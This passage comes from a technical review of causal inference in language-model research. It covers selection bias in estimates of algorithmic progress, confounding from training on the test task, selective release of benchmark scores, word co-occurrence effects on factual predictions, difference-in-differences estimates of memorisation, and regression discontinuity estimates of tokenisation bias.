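Here g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and the method assumes that it is the same for everyone. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year. Whitfill adds a term ε, which is positive when a developer's algorithms are better than average for that year:

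D_eff = D · exp(g(Y − Y₀) + ε).

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill ignores model size and assumes that enough data would bring the loss down to zero, so that L = B / D_eff^β for some constants B and β. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − βg(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The regression has no data on ε, so it leaves out the last term. This would do no harm if ε had nothing to do with the size of the dataset. But developers try out their algorithms in small experiments before they decide how much data to use in a large run, which makes algorithmic quality a confounder:

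dataset size ← algorithmic quality → loss

The size of the resulting error follows from the standard formula for omitted variable bias. Let d be the yearly growth of ln D in the sample, and define

κ = Cov(ln D, ε) / Var(ln D − dY).

This is the slope that an analyst would get by regressing ε on dataset size after removing the time trend. Since ε measures quality relative to the average for the year, it has no time trend of its own. The best linear prediction of ε from the two variables in the regression is therefore κ(ln D − dY), apart from a constant. Substituting this for ε shows what the regression estimates in a large sample:

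- the coefficient on dataset size is β(1 + κ) instead of β
- the coefficient on the year is β(g − κd) instead of βg.

The estimated rate of progress is the second divided by the first, so

ĝ = (g − κd) / (1 + κ), and ĝ − g = −κ(g + d) / (1 + κ).

Whitfill's theorem gives the sign of this bias under four assumptions: datasets have grown over time, more data lowers the loss, algorithms have improved, and κ is greater than −1. The bias then has the opposite sign to the covariance between dataset size and algorithmic quality. The regression therefore underestimates progress if developers with better algorithms use more data, and overestimates it if they use less.

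The formula also implies that β(1 + κ)(ĝ + d) = β(g + d) for any κ. So the regression correctly estimates how fast loss falls from year to year, but divides the fall wrongly between bigger datasets and better algorithms.

The direction of the bias is hard to determine. Developers with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the covariance positive. But a company that can beat its rivals with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a huge one, which would make the covariance negative.

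Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' sample, with a true rate of 0.45, or 45% a year. The regression gave an average of 16.5% when the correlation between ln D and ε was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. In the formula, these results correspond to κ of about ±0.25 and d of about 0.95, so datasets in the sample grew roughly 2.6-fold a year. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

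### Is the true rate nine times lower?

Whitfill also offers suggestive evidence on the size of the real bias. Selection cannot affect experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and these have put β at around 0.37. By Whitfill's account, Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Since the rate of progress has β in its denominator, a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their sample.

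The factor of nine is probably not a good estimate of the selection bias. It corrects the coefficient on dataset size but not the coefficient on the year, although selection distorts both. If selection explained the whole gap, 1 + κ would be 0.04/0.37, or about 0.11. Whitfill puts Ho and colleagues' estimate at about twice 0.45, or 0.9. With ĝ = 0.9 and d = 0.95, the true rate would be 0.11 × (0.9 + 0.95) − 0.95, or about −0.75. Algorithms would then have lost more than half their efficiency every year, which is implausible. This calculation relies on the simplifications in Whitfill's model, but it suggests that something other than selection accounts for much of the gap.

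One possible explanation for the gap between the exponents 0.37 and 0.04 is the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove. The experiments that give 0.37 include it as the constant E in the formula L = E + B/D^β, while Ho and colleagues generally leave it out. If the term that depends on data is a tenth of the total loss, 1% more data lowers the total by only 0.037%, so a formula without E would give an exponent close to 0.04. Leaving out E would also shrink the coefficient on the year by a similar factor, so the estimated rate of progress would hardly change. Ho and colleagues report that adding E makes no practical difference to their halving time. Whitfill's theorem still holds, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

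Anson Ho, first author of the original study, replied to the criticism in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. He accepts that the assumption of equal algorithms is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But he still estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year when better data and later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Part of his case is that studies using different methods all find rapid progress, and the post lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year.

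These studies all rely on released models, however, so the same confounder could bias all of them. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) improved the measure of the outcome. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. The scale does not make developers' choices of compute independent of their algorithms. According to Epoch AI, the study's main approach gives a rate of 6-fold a year and an alternative regression gives 20-fold.

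Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments of this kind. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Since the saving grows with scale, some of the improvement that regressions attribute to the passage of time may come from developers using more compute with a few old innovations. The experiments avoid an assumption about selection, but they stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper's yearly rate of 2.23-fold depends on the assumption that their results can be extrapolated to 10²³.

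Whitfill also suggests using an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing how much compute a developer uses. A late delivery of chips might qualify, but not if the developer's engineers spent the delay improving their algorithms, and an outsider would have trouble finding out whether they had.

### Newer models and the test they prepared for

Benchmark scores raise a further problem, because developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The two main outcomes were accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They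 fitted the regression

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The coefficient θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

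Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models scored higher because of more "training on the test task", rather than because developers had found much better ways to train. The term means using knowledge of an evaluation during training, without necessarily using any of its questions. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or choose between datasets by checking which one raises MMLU scores. The cut-off is in late 2023 because technical reports began to mention such practices then.

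An analyst can't adjust for this practice in the usual way, because developers don't publish how much of it each model had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before testing them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. Afterwards, the difference between the two groups was close to zero on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

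They also tried to reproduce the gap between newer and older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the task data and compared it with the original. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outperformed the older ones. Fine-tuning both groups further then removed the difference. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of newer and older models, because each copy differs from its original only in having been fine-tuned on the task data.

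In another experiment, the researchers used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage when they were scored by which full answer they gave the highest probability. When the researchers instead listed the options as A, B, C and D and asked for a letter, a gap about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. The MMLU gap disappeared when they scored that benchmark by the probability of each full answer. Newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore seems to come mostly from being better at multiple-choice tests, and they may not have more knowledge than older models with the same compute.

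### Mediator or confounder?

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues draw the causal graph behind their analysis. Its main paths run from recency, meaning whether a model was trained after the cut-off, to accuracy:

recency → test-task training → accuracy

recency → compute → accuracy

recency → accuracy

Test-task training is a mediator here. Newer models had more of it because they were newer, and it raised their scores. The last arrow, the direct effect, represents every other way newer models might be better at a given level of compute. The fine-tuning gives every model the same level of test-task training, so the remaining gap estimates the direct effect, and the reduction in the gap estimates the effect through this training.

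| Effect of recency, at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through test-task training | 7.1 points (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 points (3.2) |
| Direct | −0.4 points (0.9) | 0.0 points (3.2) |

The MMLU result indicates that any direct effect is small. The GSM8K result is less conclusive because its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 points, and a 6-point gain from better methods would be worthwhile.

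Now suppose that a developer wants to know whether a new architecture improves accuracy. König and colleagues draw a graph for this question in which the same variable has a different role:

architecture ← calendar time → test-task training → accuracy

Newer models are more likely both to have the new architecture and to have practised, so practice now lies on a back-door path. If newer models gain 7 points from practice, and they make up 80% of the models with the architecture but only 20% of those without it, an architecture with no effect will appear to add 4.2 points. Giving every model the same practice would correctly reduce the estimate to zero.

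Whether to adjust for practice therefore depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to answer multiple-choice questions should not adjust, because the newer model really will score 7 points higher on them, but adjustment is needed to find out whether the architecture caused the improvement. Practice can also be partly a mediator as well as a confounder, if the new architecture makes training cheaper and developers spend the savings on more practice data.

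### When does equal fine-tuning make models equal?

Fine-tuning every model on the same data gives them the same *additional* practice, but they start from different amounts. The adjustment works only if practice saturates, so that beyond some point more of it makes no difference. If s(T) is the accuracy of a model after T examples of practice, and t is the number of examples that the researchers add, they need

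s(T_new + t) = s(T_old + t).

Suppose accuracy rises steadily by 10 points over the first 50,000 examples and then stops rising. A newer model has already had 50,000 examples and an older one has had none. After 20,000 more examples each, the older model would have gained 4 points and would still be 6 behind. An analyst who stopped there would attribute those 6 points to better methods, even though the gap would disappear after 50,000 more examples each.

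Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that they used enough data because the older models caught up. The newer models could still be benefiting from their extra practice while having worse methods that offset the benefit, though it would be an odd coincidence for the two effects to cancel out. The researchers also checked whether their fine-tuning settings favoured older models. Giving each newer model the best learning rate they could find moved the MMLU gap only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

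A harder objection to dismiss is that the fine-tuning may teach the ability the test is supposed to measure. Training on six hundred thousand maths problems might make an older model better at maths, as well as more familiar with the format. König and colleagues make the related point that, after the adjustment, the comparison measures how well a model adapts to the task rather than what it learned in pretraining. For MMLU, the experiments with different formats support the familiarity explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran no comparable check for GSM8K, where the gap was largest.

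They repeated the analysis on five harder benchmarks without adapting the practice data to them. Newer models had a significant advantage on all five before fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Gap after fine-tuning | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.2 points or less | No |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 0.2 points or less | No |
| BBH (reasoning) | 1.5 points, down 40% | No |
| MATH Level 5 | Down 33% | Yes |
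| MMLU Pro | 2.4 points, down 19% | Yes |

The last two gaps could reflect real progress or practice that did not match the test. Questions in MMLU Pro have ten possible answers, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong answers from every question, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. That result favours poorly matched practice as an explanation for MMLU Pro, although the drop is small and some gap remains.

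Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which took 1,464 fine-tuning runs. They reasoned that if models have been prepared for different tests, different benchmarks should rank them differently, and equal preparation should bring the rankings closer together. The average agreement between pairs of benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better 88% of the time, up from 76%. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variance in scores.

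This supports the view that unequal practice distorts ordinary comparisons. But Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The method may work worst on these benchmarks. A consistent ranking may also reflect how well models learn from fine-tuning, which matters more to someone who plans to adapt a model than to someone who will use it as it is.

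The choice of practice data also matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, enough to reverse many comparisons. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. They first use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format, then continue on the benchmark's own questions without showing it the answers, rewarding each response whose answer matches the model's most common answer. Results varied by less than 1 point depending on which example they used.

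Wang and Heckel applied this to models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. According to the original papers, the 7-billion-parameter versions scored on average 27 points higher than their common base model. This advantage almost vanished after every model received the same preparation. Models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, kept a consistent lead, which is some reassurance that the method does not simply make all models look alike.

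However, this comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the original fine-tuning. Many of those models had been through reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the preparation gives the base model some similar training, so both groups are treated. The comparison suggests that a short, cheap treatment achieves most of what the longer ones did on these tests, but it doesn't show how much the longer ones would add to a model that never had the short one.

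### Only some models and scores are published

Public data have the same gap as a log from which a developer has deleted the failed runs, because developers decide what to release after seeing how well it does. König and colleagues cite work by Singh and others, who found that some companies test many variants of a model privately on a benchmark and publish only the best score. Publication is a collider on this path, and studying only published scores opens it:

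recipe ← developer → private testing → publication ← luck → score

Suppose two developers have equally good recipes, and scores vary between variants with a standard deviation of 3 points. One developer trains a single model and publishes its score. The other trains ten variants and publishes the highest score, which will typically be about 4.6 points above the average for its recipe. Any feature unique to the second developer's recipe, such as its optimiser or data supplier, will then appear to add about 4.6 points.

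Some of this advantage may be real. If half of the variance between scores comes from lasting differences between the variants and half from chance in the test, the chosen model is about 2.3 points better than the average variant. A new test would remove the other 2.3 points, but the comparison of recipes would still be unfair. A fair comparison would require knowing how many variants each developer tried, or the average score of all those variants.

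Selective release also affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose half of all models have large datasets and half have good algorithms, and the two are unrelated. Developers release every model except those with neither advantage. Three equally common kinds of model remain, and among them the correlation between a large dataset and good algorithms is −0.5, because any released model with a small dataset must have good algorithms. In Whitfill's simulation, a correlation of −0.5 turned a true rate of 45% a year into an estimate of 93%. The bias can therefore arise even if no developer considers its algorithms when deciding how much data to use.

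### What a regression over released models supports

Many regressions of this kind do not need a causal interpretation. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability scale explains 85% of the variation in the task length at which models start to fail, measured by how long the task takes people. Someone can use the scale to predict this length for a new release without knowing why the two are related.

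A regression can predict accurately and still misestimate causal effects, so its accuracy is not enough to support a causal claim. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their model by how well each predicted held-out data, and the chosen one explained about 91% of the variance. Omitted variable bias does not reduce that figure. If developers with larger datasets also have better algorithms, a regression will predict better by using dataset size to stand for both. Its predictions would mislead only a developer who enlarged the dataset without changing the algorithms.

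Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split their 56 models into those trained mainly on English and those trained on both English and Chinese. At equal compute, the bilingual models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K. A developer who read these differences as causal would add Chinese text to improve scores on English tests. After equal fine-tuning, however, the difference was small and no longer significant. The most likely explanation is that developers who trained on both languages also tended to include more practice for the tests.

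Including more variables in one regression does not solve this, because estimating each effect requires its own set of adjustments. Suppose an analyst regresses accuracy on date, compute, language and architecture together. Compute and architecture changed over time, so holding them fixed removes part of the effect of date. But holding date fixed is sensible when estimating the effect of architecture. The table of coefficients would then mix estimates of total and partial effects, even if the analyst had measured every confounder.

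The 56 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they belong to roughly twenty families, each from one developer and usually sharing the same data and architecture. For a question about language or architecture, the effective sample size is closer to twenty than to 56. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore group the models by family when calculating standard errors. This makes the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but it doesn't address confounding or the possibility that the effect differs between training recipes.

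An analyst can do better by comparing models only within families. Anything constant within a family, including most of a developer's algorithms and habits, then cannot bias the comparison. This works well for estimating the effect of model size, because developers often use the same recipe to train models of several sizes, but badly for dataset size, the main subject of Whitfill's criticism. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' sample, all eight Pythia models were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and all three Llama 2 models on 2 trillion, so comparisons within those families cannot reveal the effect of more data.

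## Estimating effects from the examples within a single run

Released models are hard to compare because each developer uses its own training recipe. Within a single training run, the recipe is the same for every example, so differences in engineering skill don't confound a comparison between two groups of examples. The analyst needs only the model, its training data and sometimes its checkpoints. As König and colleagues note, the approach requires many units that a developer could have treated independently, each with its own outcome.

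The two groups can still differ because developers rarely choose training data at random. Researchers have relied on three other assumptions instead of random assignment.

| Design | Unit | Treatment | Outcome | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | A question with one possible answer | The answer is the word that appears most often with the question's subject | Whether the model gives that answer | The recorded covariates include every confounder |
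| Difference-in-differences | A text | Training on it at a given step | How well the model predicts it | Without training, it would have improved as much as held-out text |
| Regression discontinuity | A fragment of a word | Having its own entry in the model's vocabulary | How well the model predicts its letters | Fragments just inside and just outside the vocabulary are alike on average |

### Knowing a fact or knowing which words go together

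A model completing "Barack Obama was born in ___" may have learned the fact, or it may give the place name that appeared most often alongside "Barack Obama" in its training data, which for BERT was Chicago. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to measure how much BERT and similar models relied on such shortcuts. Retraining the models on altered text was impractical, so the researchers counted words in the original training text, which consisted of English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

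They tested three shortcuts a model might use. It might repeat the answer from a sentence it had seen word for word. It might give the answer that most often goes with the phrasing, whoever the subject is. Or it might give the answer that most often appears with the subject, whatever the question is.

To decide what to adjust for, Elazar and colleagues drew a causal graph of how they believed facts, word counts, sentences and predictions were related. For the subject shortcut, it contains the back-door path

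top answer ← number of shared sentences → training text → model → prediction.

An answer ranks top because it shares many sentences with the subject, and those sentences can also affect the model in other ways. If a set of variables Z blocks every such path, the effect of setting X to x follows from the back-door formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

The notation do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, rather than observing that X equals x. The calculation is ordinary stratification, and the graph determines which variables belong in Z. For the subject shortcut, Z is the number of shared sentences, sorted into five bins from "at most one" to "more than 1,000". For exact sentences, Z is the phrasing, the fact and the binned count. For the phrasing shortcut, Z is whether the full sentence appeared in the training text.

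The researchers matched each top answer with the runner-up for the same subject and phrasing. For example, Apple appears in 269 sentences with its browser Safari, and Google appears in 256. Both answers are scored on the same prediction, so the estimated effect is the rate at which the model picks the top answer minus the rate at which it picks the runner-up, averaged over the bins. To separate the shortcut from real knowledge, they also wrote 194 phrasings with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that understood this sentence would have no special reason to answer "Apple".

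The table gives the estimated effects for all 32 models in percentage points. Sellam and colleagues trained the 25 reruns of BERT.

| Model | Exact sentence | Phrasing and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 reruns of BERT, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
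| RoBERTa, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

A difference between two average rates can't show which individual predictions used the subject shortcut, so Elazar and colleagues' reading of the first row, that BERT-base bases 18.5% of its predictions on that shortcut, is too strong. The shortcut's effect also varied widely by kind of question. Across the 25 reruns, it was 58 points for questions about capital cities but only 2 points for questions about places of birth, like the one in the Obama example.

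### What the adjustment could have missed

Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of most non-experimental studies, including their own. A person's name is one possible confounder. A model that has read about many Italians in Rome may guess that Enrico Fermi was born there because the name sounds Italian. Fermi's Italian origins also make his name appear with Rome more often. The number of times Fermi and Rome appear together would then correlate with the prediction even if the sentences that mention both had no influence on the model.

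The researchers ran two checks for the subject shortcut. A hypothetical model that always answers correctly would show an effect of 0.2 points, so correct answers alone do not produce the result. Untrained models with random weights showed effects of less than half a point, so the method itself does not produce the result either. The second check can't detect confounders such as Italian names, because an untrained model has not learned which names are Italian.

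The 25 reruns don't help with confounding either. Their estimates for the subject shortcut have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but all 25 models were trained on the same text, so any confounder in it would bias them all in the same way. Elazar and colleagues left a sensitivity analysis to future work. By the formula used earlier for hidden confounders, a property that makes an answer 30 points more likely would have to be 59 percentage points more common among top answers than among runners-up to explain all 17.8 points. Judging whether any property comes close to that requires knowledge of language and the world beyond the word counts.

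The bins are also coarse. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, and both counts fall in the highest bin. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of being the top answer with the effect of appearing together about ten times as often. Narrower bins would separate these effects better but would leave fewer comparable pairs, possibly none in some bins.

More generally, finding a pattern in a dataset is different from putting it there, a distinction that *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) makes for artificial languages. Selecting datasets that have some property changes which sources they are likely to have come from, while enforcing the property does not. Similarly, text often mentions Obama with Chicago because he lived and worked there, and that fact affects many other sentences too.

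Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) later did intervene on the text, in *Rewriting History*. They took a saved checkpoint, edited the documents it was about to train on so that certain words no longer appeared together, repeated that stretch of training, and compared the result with the original next checkpoint. Their experiments support the earlier link between word counts and behaviour, but also show that words appearing together is not the only cause. This treatment is narrower than the one in the 2022 study, because the checkpoint had already trained on documents in which the words did appear together.

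Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, also changed the training text. Models fine-tuned on text that stated facts explicitly tended to learn which words go together, which was of little use for reasoning. Text that only implied the facts worked much better. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in newer models, the number of times a subject and an answer appeared together correlated at 0.82 with a measure of how simply the model represents the relation between them, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. That result is open to the same confounding as the 2022 study, but the retraining and fine-tuning experiments are much less open to it. There is therefore good evidence that shared words affect what a model learns, but the 17.8 points are only a rough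 guide to the size of the effect.

### Memorisation and parallel trends

An analyst who can follow the same texts over time doesn't need to list every confounder. Lesci and colleagues used this approach to measure memorisation. In the notation introduced earlier, and with G(x) for the step at which the model trained on text x, the average effect that they estimate is

τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g],

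where ∞ again means that the model never trained on the text.

The obvious estimate compares text the model has trained on with held-out text at the same checkpoint. It is unbiased if both come from the same distribution and texts are assigned to training at random. But developers often remove duplicates from the training set and leave them in the held-out validation set. Held-out text may then be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

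Difference-in-differences allows for such a gap as long as it stays constant. Write Ȳ_c(g) for the average log-probability at checkpoint c of texts trained on at step g, and Ȳ_c(∞) for that of held-out texts. The estimate is

τ̂(g, c) = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

In an invented example, the average log-probability of a batch is −120 just before the model trains on it and −110 some time afterwards. Over the same period, that of held-out text rises from −121 to −117 because the model is getting better at language in general.

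| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −120 | −110 | +10 |
| Held-out text | −121 | −117 | +4 |
| Difference | +1 | +7 | **+6** |

The estimate is 10 − 4 = 6. A before-and-after comparison would have given 10, and a comparison of the final values 7. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 6 means that training on a typical text in the batch made that text about 400 times more probable.

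The estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. "No anticipation" means that training on a text has no effect before it happens, so the batch would have scored −120 at that point even if the model were never going to train on it. "Parallel trends" means that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's score would have improved by the same 4 points as the held-out text's. The missing outcome is therefore −120 + 4 = −116, 6 below the observed −110.

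Tracking the same texts also usually makes the estimate more precise, because a text that is hard to predict before training tends to stay hard afterwards. Difference-in-differences has a smaller variance than the simple comparison whenever the correlation between texts' scores at the two checkpoints is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, its variance is a fifth as large.

### When would the trends not be parallel?

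Suppose the validation set contains more computer code than the training batch does, and the model is improving quickly at code. Scores on the validation set would then improve by more than scores on the batch would have if the model hadn't trained on it, and the estimate would be too low. An analyst can look for this problem in earlier checkpoints. If the model trained on a batch at step 50,000, its scores on that batch at steps 10,000, 20,000 and so on come from before that training, and they should have risen in parallel with its scores on the validation set. Parallel trends up to step 50,000 make it more believable that the trends would have stayed parallel without training on the batch, but they can't prove it.

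The parallel trends assumption was doubtful for checkpoints that a developer chose to fix because of a bad score, since some of those scores would have recovered anyway. It is far more plausible here because the developer shuffled the texts and did not choose batches by recent performance. Because the texts are shuffled and come from the same deduplicated set, those the model has not yet trained on can serve as another comparison group.

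Whether the parallel trends assumption holds also depends on the scale of measurement. If one text's probability rises from 1% to 2% and another's rises from 10% to 20%, the trends are parallel in log-probability because both probabilities double. They are not parallel in probability, because the increases are 1 and 10 percentage points.

Copies can break both assumptions. If the model has already trained on a copy of a text, its starting score on that text is too high, and the estimate measures only the effect of training on it again. If the training data contains a copy of a held-out text, the model memorises it, which raises the held-out score and again makes the estimate too low. An analyst with access to the training data can search for copies, although loose paraphrases are harder to find. Lesci and colleagues used models trained on deduplicated data, studied mainly the first pass through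 it, and checked with the developers that the validation set had not been used for training. Even without copies, effects that spread from one training example to another can also bias the estimate.

### What the Pythia models remembered

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of models from 2023 whose training data and checkpoints are public. They sampled about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones, and scored them at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They used models with 70 million to 12 billion weights but left out the 2.8-billion-weight model because its checkpoints might not have matched the recorded data order, in which case the model would already have trained on some texts in the "before" column.

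Larger models memorised more and for longer. In the smallest model, the effect of a text was no longer detectable at later checkpoints. In the others, memorisation faded and then levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Texts from early in training had the strongest effect at the first checkpoint afterwards, but by the end of the first pass, the effect of many batches was no longer statistically significant. The most recent batches were the best remembered. The patterns for the 12-billion-parameter and 410-million-parameter models were very similar, so smaller models could help predict what a larger one will remember.

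The researchers suggest that the learning rate explains the effect of order. It is high early in training, so each text changes the weights a lot, but later updates soon overwrite the change. This is plausible, but a single run has only one learning-rate schedule, so the learning rate always changes with position in training. Because the developers shuffled the data, the study provides good evidence that position matters. Showing that the learning rate is the reason would require runs with different schedules.

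Pythia's developers had earlier found that the order of training examples made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that their results differ because the two studies measured memorisation differently. In their own data for the 410-million-parameter model, the immediate effect appeared in log-probabilities but mostly not in the share of tokens predicted correctly.

A later experiment supports their finding about order. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights. They chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the texts with no copies are a valid control group and there is no need to assume parallel trends. In six further runs with 1 billion weights, they restricted the insertions to one part of training. By the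 end of training, the model had forgotten texts inserted only in the first quarter. It remembered more when all the insertions came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. The 8-billion model also needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the 1-billion model.

Both studies therefore support putting sensitive text early in training if it has to be included. *Hubble* provides the stronger evidence, but it required new training runs, whereas the Pythia study needed only existing checkpoints.

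Other methods fill in the missing outcome differently. One common measure counts a text as memorised if the model can continue it word for word from its opening. This implicitly assumes that a model never trained on the text could not do so, which is reasonable for a long passage from a novel but not for a list of the months. According to *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), an analyst can approximate the missing outcome with the model's loss on unseen strings of similar frequency. This replaces parallel trends with the assumption that equally frequent strings are equally easy to predict. Randomised retraining is another option, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition of memorisation based on it.

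Unlike retraining, difference-in-differences gives only an average effect over the texts in a batch. An author who wants to know whether a model memorised a particular book would learn little from an average of 6, because the effect could be 0 for that book and 12 for another.

### The last words into the vocabulary

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it, provides a natural experiment. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. Each join adds one token to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one token. Otherwise the model may read it as "he" followed by "llo".

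*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the probability a model gives to a string of letters changes when that string has its own entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary. Comparing all the strings inside the vocabulary with those outside it would be misleading, because strings get in by being frequent and models predict frequent strings better anyway. The usual adjustment for rank is also impossible, because the vocabulary contains only the strings ranked above a cutoff, which leaves no overlap between the two groups at any rank.

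Regression discontinuity compares strings on either side of the cutoff. The string ranked 31,990th is much like the one ranked 32,010th, except that the first has its own token. Let r be a string's rank and K the cutoff. The effect at the cutoff is

ψ = lim_{r→K⁻} E[Y | r] − lim_{r→K⁺} E[Y | r],

where Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the string's letters across the places where they occur, and the two limits approach K from inside and outside the vocabulary. Few strings lie right at the cutoff, so the researchers used a window of 5,000 strings around it and fitted

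Y = α + β · r/1000 + ψW + error,

with W = 1 for strings in the vocabulary. The line captures any gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump.

In a model with 57 million weights, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The jump of 2.88 means that having its own token makes a string more than 17 times as probable. With WordPiece, another method of building vocabularies, the jump was 2.51. In models with 340 million and 850 million weights, the jump was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The comparisons between sizes use only one run per size, all with the same seed.

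Theory gives the true effect in two cases. A perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser split it, so the effect would be zero. An untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 a probability of about 1/32,000, so a string that needs two tokens has a probability of about 1/32,000², and the effect is at least ln 32,000, or about 10.4. As expected, the estimates were large at first and fell sharply within 2,000 steps. They then rose slowly, although the model was still getting better at predicting text.

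### Is there anything special about rank 32,000?

The design relies on continuity, meaning that the average potential outcomes, with and without a separate token, change smoothly with rank at the cutoff. This assumption would fail if something else changed there, for example if the developer had stopped at that rank because the strings after it were mostly fragments of web addresses. It would also fail if the developer had added favourite words to the vocabulary by hand, since the strings inside the cutoff would then include words chosen for reasons other than rank.

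Neither problem is likely in this study. Lesci and colleagues built a list of 320,000 strings by a fixed rule and cut it off at sizes set beforehand. They had to train their own models, because developers rarely publish which strings would have come next after the cutoff.

Data can reveal many but not all violations of continuity. The length and frequency of strings should not jump at the cutoff, and the regression should find no effect at a fake cutoff such as 31,000. Lesci and colleagues also varied the window size and the shape of the fitted curve. Estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar results. They excluded strings that form part of longer strings in the vocabulary, because treating one would affect the other.

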